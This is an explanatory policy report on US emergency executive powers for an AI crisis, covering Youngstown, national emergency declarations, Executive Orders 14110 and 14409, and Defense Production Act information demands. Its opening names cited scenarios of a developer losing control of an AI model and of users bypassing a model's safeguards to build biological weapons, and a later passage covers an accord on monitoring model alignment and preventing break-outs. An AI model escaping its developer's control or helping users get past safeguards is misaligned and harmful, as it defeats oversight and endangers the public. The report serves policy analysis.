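# Emergency and expedited executive powers available for responding to an AI crisis

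## What emergency executive power is and how to judge it

Emergency executive power is the legal authority of a president, and the agencies under the president, to impose binding requirements in a crisis without waiting for Congress to pass a new law or for the ordinary rulemaking process to finish. In the United States, Congress has granted this power through many statutes, passed decades apart to deal with wars, embargoes, epidemics and cyberattacks. Each statute has its own trigger, responsible official and limits.

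Artificial intelligence could cause a crisis in which officials turn to these statutes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three scenarios. In the first, a developer hands much of its research to a new model and loses control of it. In the second, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, which are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In the third, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. Any of these crises could unfold faster than Congress can act, so the response would depend on powers the executive already holds.

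### Where the power comes from

The president and the agencies may act only on authority that a statute or the Constitution gives them. The Constitution's only express provision for a crisis allows the suspension of habeas corpus (a detained person's right to go before a judge) during rebellion or invasion.

The governing case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers in a pay dispute called a strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The order cited no particular statute. The Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law on industrial mobilization, had a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The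 companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three. Justice Black, writing for the Court, held that the power had to come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither.

Courts have since relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three groups according to Congress's position on them. When Congress has authorized a measure, expressly or by implication, the president's authority is at its maximum and a challenger carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on the office's own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where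 the result tends to depend more on events than on legal theory. When the measure goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, presidential power is at its lowest, and the measure stands only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had already provided for seizing plants that fail to fill compulsory government orders, for condemning property, and for dealing with national strikes by other means, and Truman had used none of these.

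*Youngstown* leaves more room than its result suggests for a president to claim an inherent power to halt a dangerous AI model. According to Justia's annotated guide to the case, *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress*, four of the six justices in the majority cared less about Justice Black's theory than about Congress having considered seizure and refused to authorize it. Justice Clark, one of the four, thought that where Congress has laid down no procedure, the president's power depends on the gravity of the situation. Justice Burton said he was not addressing an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Since Congress has passed no law on halting AI models, a government lawyer would place such an order in the twilight zone and cite the danger to justify it.

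Justice Jackson wrote that the framers knew what emergencies were and probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". He argued that Congress could grant standby powers easily and safely, and by 1939 it had done so in 99 statutes. As Diamond (2026) notes in *One Emergency After Another*, Chief Justice Roberts echoed Jackson's warning in February 2026, when the Court struck down the global tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency statute. An order based on inherent power alone would be legally risky, and a developer could challenge it in court within days, so government lawyers look for a statute. Stretching an old statute to cover a new problem is also risky because of the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress for measures of vast economic or political significance.

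### The ordinary route: notice and comment

When an agency has statutory authority and wants to bind a whole industry, it normally makes a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and later requirements set the steps, which lawyers call notice and comment:

1. The agency gathers evidence and drafts a proposal, usually with an estimate of costs and benefits. No general deadline applies, and this stage often takes longer than all the others.
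2. A White House office reviews the draft if the rule is significant. It has up to 90 days and can extend them.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments from anyone who cares to send them. The Act sets no minimum period. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.
4. Staff read the comments, revise the text and write answers to the significant objections, because a court can throw out a rule that ignores them. The White House office then has up to 90 days for a second review.
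5. The agency publishes the final rule, which ordinarily takes effect no sooner than 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule.

With full review periods and a 60-day comment window, the waiting periods total 270 days, or 300 for a major rule, not counting drafting. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, looked at 16 rules and found that the whole process took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen.

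The fast tools avoid this sequence in different ways. An agency with "good cause" may publish a binding rule first and take comments afterwards. An agency may also skip rulemaking and send an order or a letter to a single company. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which is one reason measures against foreign targets move faster than domestic ones. Without advance comments, companies lose the chance to point out a mistake before it does damage, and the agency loses a written record it could use to defend itself in court.

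### What a declaration of national emergency does

The best-known emergency instrument is a declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Before the Act, a president could activate every standby power at once by proclaiming an emergency, and proclamations from 1933 and 1950 were still in effect in the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) explains that the president must now formally declare the emergency and specify which statutory powers are being activated. The president then publishes the declaration and sends it to Congress. No vote or hearing comes first, so a president can do all this in a day.

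The declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has placed in other laws. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 such provisions, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. Some are drastic, such as the power to take over or shut down communications facilities. According to Diamond, nearly 100 provisions require only the declaration. Others add conditions. For example, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most sanctions, covers only transactions with a foreign element.

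Declaring a national emergency does not give a president general power to do whatever the emergency seems to require. Goitein gives an example from 2025, when President Trump had taken control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control, but none of the 137 provisions gives a president any authority over that police force. Likewise, declaring an "AI emergency" would put no duty on any developer until the president or an agency used a specific statute that applies to that developer.

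A president can easily extend a national emergency. A declaration lapses after a year unless, in the 90 days before its anniversary, the president publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress. President Trump did this in March 2026 for the trade emergency he had declared on April 2, 2025, even though the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs a month or so earlier. His message appears in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found 37 emergencies in effect in November 2021, the oldest of them declared over Iran in November 1979. POGO, a watchdog group, puts the number at more than 40 in its fact sheet *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*.

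National emergencies are hard to end against a president's wishes. Congress could originally end one by a resolution that needed no presidential signature. The Supreme Court invalidated that kind of resolution in 1983, and since 1985 Congress has had to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. *National Emergencies Act* (Greene 2025) lists 16 termination resolutions submitted by February 2025, of which Congress had enacted one. Courts often treat the declaration itself as a political question that judges should not decide, but they are much readier to rule on what the president does with it, as the tariff case showed.

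### Speed, durability and contestability

Speed, durability, and contestability are three ways to compare tools as different as a sanctions order and a cybersecurity directive. Speed is the number of days from the triggering event, or from the decision to act, until someone outside the government is legally bound. An executive order that tells an agency to write a rule within 180 days therefore binds no company on the day the president signs it. Durability is how long an action stays in force before it expires, the government withdraws or replaces it, or a court strikes it down. Contestability is how easily an affected party can get a court to block the action, and on what grounds. The usual grounds are that no statute authorizes the action, that the agency skipped a required procedure, or that the action violates a constitutional right.

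Truman's steel seizure shows that the three criteria can diverge. The seizure was fast, with the Secretary's orders going out to the companies at once. It was also highly contestable, and the companies won an injunction after 22 days on the ground that no law allowed the seizure. The appeals court suspended the injunction, however, so the seizure lasted 55 days. That is a failure for a labor policy. In an AI crisis, though, the aim might be to keep a model offline for two weeks while engineers repair the systems it can attack, and a legally weak order that survives for 55 days could be enough. A rule meant to govern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, would need a much firmer legal basis.

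### What a government would need in an AI crisis

The scenarios that Wasil and colleagues describe, and recent events, point to five needs.

- Information: what the model can do, who has access to it and what has gone wrong. In the loss-of-control scenario some of the developer's own employees are alarmed, and they do not know whom in the government to tell.
- A halt to training or to deployment, including deployment inside the company, since a model can do dangerous work on its developer's own research before any customer sees it.
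- Restrictions on chips and model weights. With weights, timing is nearly everything. Once a thief has a copy, Wasil and colleagues warn, the government's ability to respond may shrink badly.
- Patching of vulnerable systems, many of them private. In early December 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Urging binds nobody.
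- Compute for defense, meaning processing power, mostly specialized chips in data centers, on which the government could test models or run defensive ones. Private companies own most of it.

Existing statutes give the executive branch varying degrees of authority over information, exports, federal computer systems and access to compute. But as of December 2026, no federal statute expressly lets an agency order a private developer to stop training or releasing an AI model.

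Several members of Congress want to change that, though their bills are all still proposals. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, though most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

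The executive has meanwhile found an indirect way to halt AI models. President Trump's AI executive order of June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of models, a clause that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats as the most important in the order. That same month, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure on Fable 5 as a ban on its use by foreigners, but according to the Center for American Progress, the controls forced the models off public access altogether, which it sees as the beginnings of "de facto licensing". An agency can therefore sometimes obtain a halt without a statute that provides for one by using a law written for another purpose, but it must act within that law's limits.

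*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest survey of how far existing powers can be applied to AI. Written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was still in force, it examines whether the executive could track and license AI hardware, and the creation and spread of frontier models, without new legislation. It concludes that existing powers do not together provide an oversight regime. Of the eleven groups of authorities it covers, some deliberately far-fetched, it rates five as particularly promising: the DPA, the export control regulations, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers.

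*Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, is more hopeful and argues that relying on current powers is the most effective approach, at least in the near term. The disagreement is partly about what the powers are needed for. A licensing regime has to cover every developer for years, whereas a crisis measure may need to restrain only one company for two weeks, and the Institute's "no" does not settle whether existing law allows that. The Institute also declined to estimate whether any of the eleven powers would survive in court, because the outcome would depend too heavily on how an agency used it.

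## Executive orders: quick to sign, limited in reach

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. According to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), each order has a number, cites the authority the president relies on and appears in the Federal Register. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) analyzes each order's cost.

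A 1962 order by President Kennedy sets the usual path for a draft executive order. White House staff or an agency writes the text and sends it to OMB, which collects the views of the departments concerned. The Justice Department then checks the draft's form and legality, the Office of the Federal Register corrects the text, and the president signs. No statute requires this clearance, so a president in a hurry can shorten or skip it.

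An executive order binds the people who work for the president. As the law professor Olivier Sylvain notes in Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court*, executive orders do not by their own terms bind the public. They reach companies in two ways.

The first is a statute. Where Congress has given a power to the president, an order can use it directly. For example, an order freezing a foreign firm's assets under IEEPA binds American banks at once. Where Congress has given the power to an agency, the order only directs the agency to act, and companies have no new obligations until it does.

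An executive order can also work through contracts, because the president can tell agencies what to buy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in July 2025 President Trump barred the government from using AI models with ideological biases. A developer that sells nothing to the federal government can ignore that order. A president with neither a statute nor a contract to rely on is in the same position as Truman in the steel case.

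Most orders also end with standard clauses stating that officials must follow existing law, that the order provides no new money, and that nobody may sue to enforce it. So if an agency misses a deadline in an executive order, companies and the public have no remedy under the order, and only the president can insist that the agency comply.

A president can revoke an executive order, whether their own or a predecessor's, with a single sentence in another order, without having to give reasons or consult anyone. Regulations that an agency has already issued under the order are harder to remove, because the agency must normally go through rulemaking again to repeal them.

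### The life of Executive Order 14110

The clearest example is Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and gave more than 50 federal entities over 100 tasks, on subjects from cybersecurity and biological risk to immigration, labor and civil rights. Most of the tasks were due within a year.

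Despite its size, the executive order required little of companies. The entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government. Its main direct requirement for developers was to report on their most powerful models, a duty based on the Defense Production Act.

Agencies largely kept to the timetable. OMB had 150 days to issue rules for the government's own use of AI and published them on the last day, March 28, 2024. In October 2024 the Biden White House announced that agencies had finished every task due in the first year, more than 100 in all. An order can get agencies to act when they share the president's goals.

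President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The order had lasted 448 days, and he cancelled it in a single order that revoked 78 of Biden's actions. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5 of the new order, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

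Some of that work survived. OMB's rules on government use of AI stayed in effect until OMB replaced them on April 3, 2025, 73 days after Biden's order was revoked. The testing agreements lasted longer. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the standards agency NIST, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, work that NIST described as building on the order. Because the agreements were with the companies, they did not depend on the order remaining in force. The Trump administration kept the unit and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see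 what the models can do without them.

### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

By May the administration had a new reason to want those agreements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, which appeared able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them. Anthropic, then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, limited the model to a small group of partners such as banks and large technology companies. The law firm Jones Walker reports that on April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic shared the model.

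White House staff were meanwhile drafting an executive order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that dealt mostly with the government's own computer defenses. It also directed agencies to design a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. On May 20 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying in. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had called the president that morning and reportedly relayed industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

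Twelve days later, on June 2, he signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. The text is nearly identical to the leaked draft, as Pompilio notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The most significant change, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, cut the review window from 90 days to 30 after companies argued that the longer period would slow their releases. Jones Walker infers that officials saw the window as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. The firm may be right about the motive, but that does not settle whether 30 days is long enough to find a model's dangerous abilities.

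The full text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials two sets of deadlines. Within 30 days, by July 2, military and civilian agencies had to give priority to defending their networks, with CISA issuing binding directives to the civilian ones. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry for finding and patching software flaws. Within 60 days, by August 1, several agencies had to design the framework for reviewing new models. The order provides for three steps:

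1. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber abilities.
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

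Every step is optional, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The definition also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but had modest hacking ability would fall outside it.

The president signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, no more than 62 days after the announcement of Mythos and far faster than an ordinary rule could be issued. But the order did not bind any developer then or later.

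### What the framework had produced by autumn

Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies met the July 2 deadlines because the order requires no public progress report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated July 9, lists each task and its due date without recording whether any agency had finished. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

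On August 3, the White House announced that the framework due that month was ready, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. They had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

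Most of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting accepted it. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers are to submit models close to launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would have limited access. The limit on employee access could matter a good deal, because it would affect a developer's internal use of an unreleased model, which outside rules seldom cover. The arrangement appears to exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including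 the Chinese releases that, in Nolan's account, worry Washington most.

Some reviews did take place that summer. Forlini lists government work with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google's announcement on July 21 that it had given officials early access to a cyber model. Both came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of case-by-case cooperation more than of the framework itself. Meta was slower to join, and the White House was publicly pressing it in June to submit its models, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

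Twenty-eight organizations asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework, including groups that seldom agree, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that some portions may need to stay secret. But it argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and leaves Congress to write AI law without seeing the executive's own standards. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared that month.

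### "Super intelligence" and the accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a second order and, with six executives, a separate accord. News coverage treated them as one, but they impose different requirements on different people.

The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, applies only to federal agencies. They must write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites and reports. The legal definition stays the same, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, as Stanciuc explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition to Congress. Because the order required nothing difficult of anyone, Trump could sign it about a week after floating the new name at the United Nations.

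The accord is an agreement with companies. Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had joined the testing agreements in May and the August meeting, is not on the list. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

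- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

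The reports go to the company's directors. Mascellino's account mentions no agency with a right to see them, and the accord sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Until then, the closest thing to enforcement is probably the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive business practices, which might apply to a company that publicly promised audits and did not carry them out. No one has tested that theory on this accord.

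### The dispute over governing this way

The law professor J. Benton Heath thinks Executive Order 14409 is less of a turn toward regulation than the press supposed. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, he describes it as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, accountability in court. He thinks the order gave up nothing by disclaiming licensing, since it cites no specific statute and courts would have quickly stopped a compulsory scheme without one.

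Heath worries most about what happens if companies do cooperate. The NSA can designate a model under secret criteria, after which the government and the developer choose the "trusted partners" who may use it. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the early-access stage may last, so a powerful model could remain available only to favored partners indefinitely. Heath argues that leading companies have reason to accept this because it protects their position, and the agencies are to design the framework only with AI developers. He acknowledges that the order may have no effect.

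Others share parts of this criticism. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected standards. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom O'Brien interviewed, called the order a step in the right direction but feared that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic. Such a company would also find the scheme hard to challenge in court, because it would have to show a legal injury, which is difficult for a firm that volunteered.

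The case for executive orders starts with the lack of other fast options. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing after the cancelled signing, accepted that a review window delays releases and that choosing partners lets officials pick winners, but they thought these drawbacks were worth accepting. They argued that without a settled process, the government gets access through back channels on terms that change from case to case, and that when a serious AI-enabled attack comes, a White House under pressure will improvise and overreach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president made a broader version of the case in September, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

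Speed is a sound argument for using executive orders. Officials were reviewing an OpenAI model within about five weeks of the June order, faster than any rulemaking could have allowed. The argument that an order creates a settled process is weaker than it was in May, because outsiders cannot read the framework, so it does little to replace the case-by-case dealing that Frazier and Rozenshtein objected to.

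Neither side has good evidence on whether cooperation holds when a company would rather refuse. The June export controls kept Anthropic's newest models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. OpenAI and Google opened their models to review in the following weeks, knowing what had happened to Anthropic.

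## Defense Production Act demands for information

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government compel developers to provide much of the information that Executive Order 14409 only invites them to share. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Act for that purpose, and another president could do the same while the Act is in force. As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, but most of it expires on December 11.

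### What the Act contains

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. It originally had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, among them the powers to requisition property and to set price and wage ceilings. The first of these was the procedure that Truman's lawyers had found too cumbersome in the steel strike, so a president can no longer use it to take over a data center, even slowly. Three titles remain:

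- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders.
- Title III pays for production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII holds the definitions, the power to demand information, rules for voluntary agreements with industry, the review of foreign investments and the expiry date.

The powers in all three titles serve "national defense", a term Congress has widened over the years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure protection in 2003. Presidents have used the Act for missiles, baby formula, vaccines, clean energy and natural gas.

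The definition doesn't mention AI, but a government lawyer could easily argue that it applies. A model that can break into the control systems of a power grid threatens critical infrastructure, and one that helps someone make a biological weapon is a homeland security matter.

### Expiry dates and lapses

The Act has always had an expiry date. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The 2014 renewal lasted five years, and the 2018 renewal lasted six, until September 30, 2025. On November 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), President Trump signed a funding law that extended the Act, which had been out of force for about six weeks.

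Since then Congress has briefly extended the Act three times. The November law extended it to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense act passed in December extended it to September 30. A stopgap funding law then extended it to December 11, 2026, in a clause reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026). The House passed that law on September 1 by 370 votes to 48, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). On October 8 the administration announced up to $150 million in new Title III spending for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

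It is uncertain whether the Act will remain in force after December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that another stopgap funding bill was the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested an end date of March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress again included a clause to do so.

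H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Act for longer, until September 30, 2031, limit Title I to declared emergencies, and set up a subcommittee to study technologies including AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on March 4, 2026, according to *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. In June, a similar rewrite of the Act went to the House Rules Committee (2026) as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill.

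Four provisions of the Act have no expiry date: the ban on wage and price controls without Congress's approval, the protection from lawsuits for companies that obey an order under the Act, the rules for voluntary agreements, and the review of foreign investments. Voluntary agreements could matter in an AI crisis because they give competitors a defense against antitrust claims when they coordinate at the government's request. Developers could still agree on joint precautions while the Act's other provisions have lapsed.

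Contracts signed before a lapse also continue. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts but could arguably place new rated orders under existing ones.

It is unclear whether the power to demand information survives a lapse of the Act. Section 705 lets the president demand information while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". But section 717, the expiry clause (*Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code), ends all of Title VII apart from listed exceptions, and section 705 is not listed. A government lawyer would argue that the two-year clause is specific and would have no effect if the power expired with the rest of the title. A company would answer that Congress listed the sections that survive and left this one out.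 Both readings are reasonable, so a company that receives a demand during a lapse has a good reason to refuse and wait for a judge to rule.

Waiting is also risky, because Congress sometimes backdates its renewals. The Act expired in October 1990 and was revived about ten months later, then expired again in March 1992 and was revived about eight months later. Both renewals took effect from the day of expiry. The Constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that was not a crime when it was committed, but a backdated renewal could still strengthen the government's case in a civil suit.

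### Section 705 step by step

The text of section 705, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administering or enforcing the Act. A demand goes through five steps:

1. The president, or an official who holds the power by delegation, decides to ask. A 2012 executive order hands most of the Act's powers to department heads. For industry surveys the usual agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.
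2. Officials define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.
3. The agency sends the demand, which can be a questionnaire, a subpoena or a regulation. It can require existing information, new reports and the keeping of records. It can also require sworn testimony and an inspection of the company's papers, premises or property.
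4. The company answers. It may supply certified copies in place of original records and ask for confidential treatment, and anyone under subpoena may bring a lawyer.
5. If the company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal of any demand is also a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

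The fine would be trivial for a leading AI developer, even at the $100,000 that H.R. 7688 proposes. Contempt and the threat of prison for individual executives are stronger deterrents.

Section 705 sets no waiting period and does not require a judge's advance approval, so an agency could draft a demand and deliver it the same day. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies normally needs clearance from the White House budget office. That process includes public comment periods, which an emergency procedure can shorten. Few companies train frontier models, so an agency could avoid this requirement by sending its demand to nine or fewer of them.

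A company that objects can refuse and make the government go to court, or it can sue first, but neither option is promising. Since *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), courts have generally enforced an agency's demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. The company's best argument is therefore usually that the statute does not cover the inquiry.

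Until 2023 the government typically used this power to survey industries. Congress amended the statute in 2003 to explicitly cover this use, including studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense. BIS picks a sector, sends its companies a compulsory questionnaire, writes a report and moves on to another sector. A survey that the Pentagon and BIS announced in November 2026 follows the same pattern. According to Newsroom America, it will ask about 500 manufacturers what is holding back industrial 3D printing for defense.

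If the Act lapsed, the Pentagon would have a partial substitute in *Data collection authority of President*, a separate defense statute in the U.S. Code that grants an almost identical power in nearly the same words. That power can be used only to administer certain chapters of defense law, so it fits questions about military suppliers better than questions about a consumer chatbot.

### How Executive Order 14110 used it

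President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first group was companies developing, or intending to develop, very capable general-purpose models. They had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both the training process and the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. The second group was anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

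The order set provisional thresholds, to apply until Commerce wrote its own:

- For most models, the line was more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which was above public estimates for any model then released.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many.
- For clusters, it was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in one data center joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

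A cluster running at exactly the third threshold, 10^20 operations per second, would reach the first threshold, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs get perhaps a third of the theoretical peak, so it would take about five weeks. Officials would therefore learn from a cluster report where someone could train a reportable model within weeks, possibly before anyone had started.

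On January 29, 2024, a day after the deadline, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, especially safety test results. The White House did not name the companies.

Those first demands worked like an ordinary survey. On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed regulation to make the duty permanent. A US company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing new to declare would have to confirm that to BIS. The proposal kept the main threshold for models and raised the networking speed in the cluster definition to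 300 gigabits per second.

| Step | Date | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden signs the order | October 30, 2023 | 0 |
| Deadline for the first demands | January 28, 2024 | 90 |
| White House announces the demands | January 29, 2024 | 91 |
| BIS publishes the proposed quarterly rule | September 11, 2024 | 317 |
| Comment period closes | October 11, 2024 | 347 |
| President Trump revokes the order | January 20, 2025 | 448 |

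BIS did not issue a final rule in the more than three months between the end of the comment period and the change of president, and the scheme ended when the order was revoked.

The slow rulemaking was as much BIS's choice as a legal requirement. Section 709 of the Act exempts its regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements and requires only publication and at least 30 days of comment. If urgent and compelling circumstances make those steps impracticable, an agency can issue a temporary regulation and take comments later. BIS could probably have put a quarterly reporting rule in force by the spring of 2024 if it had treated the matter as a crisis.

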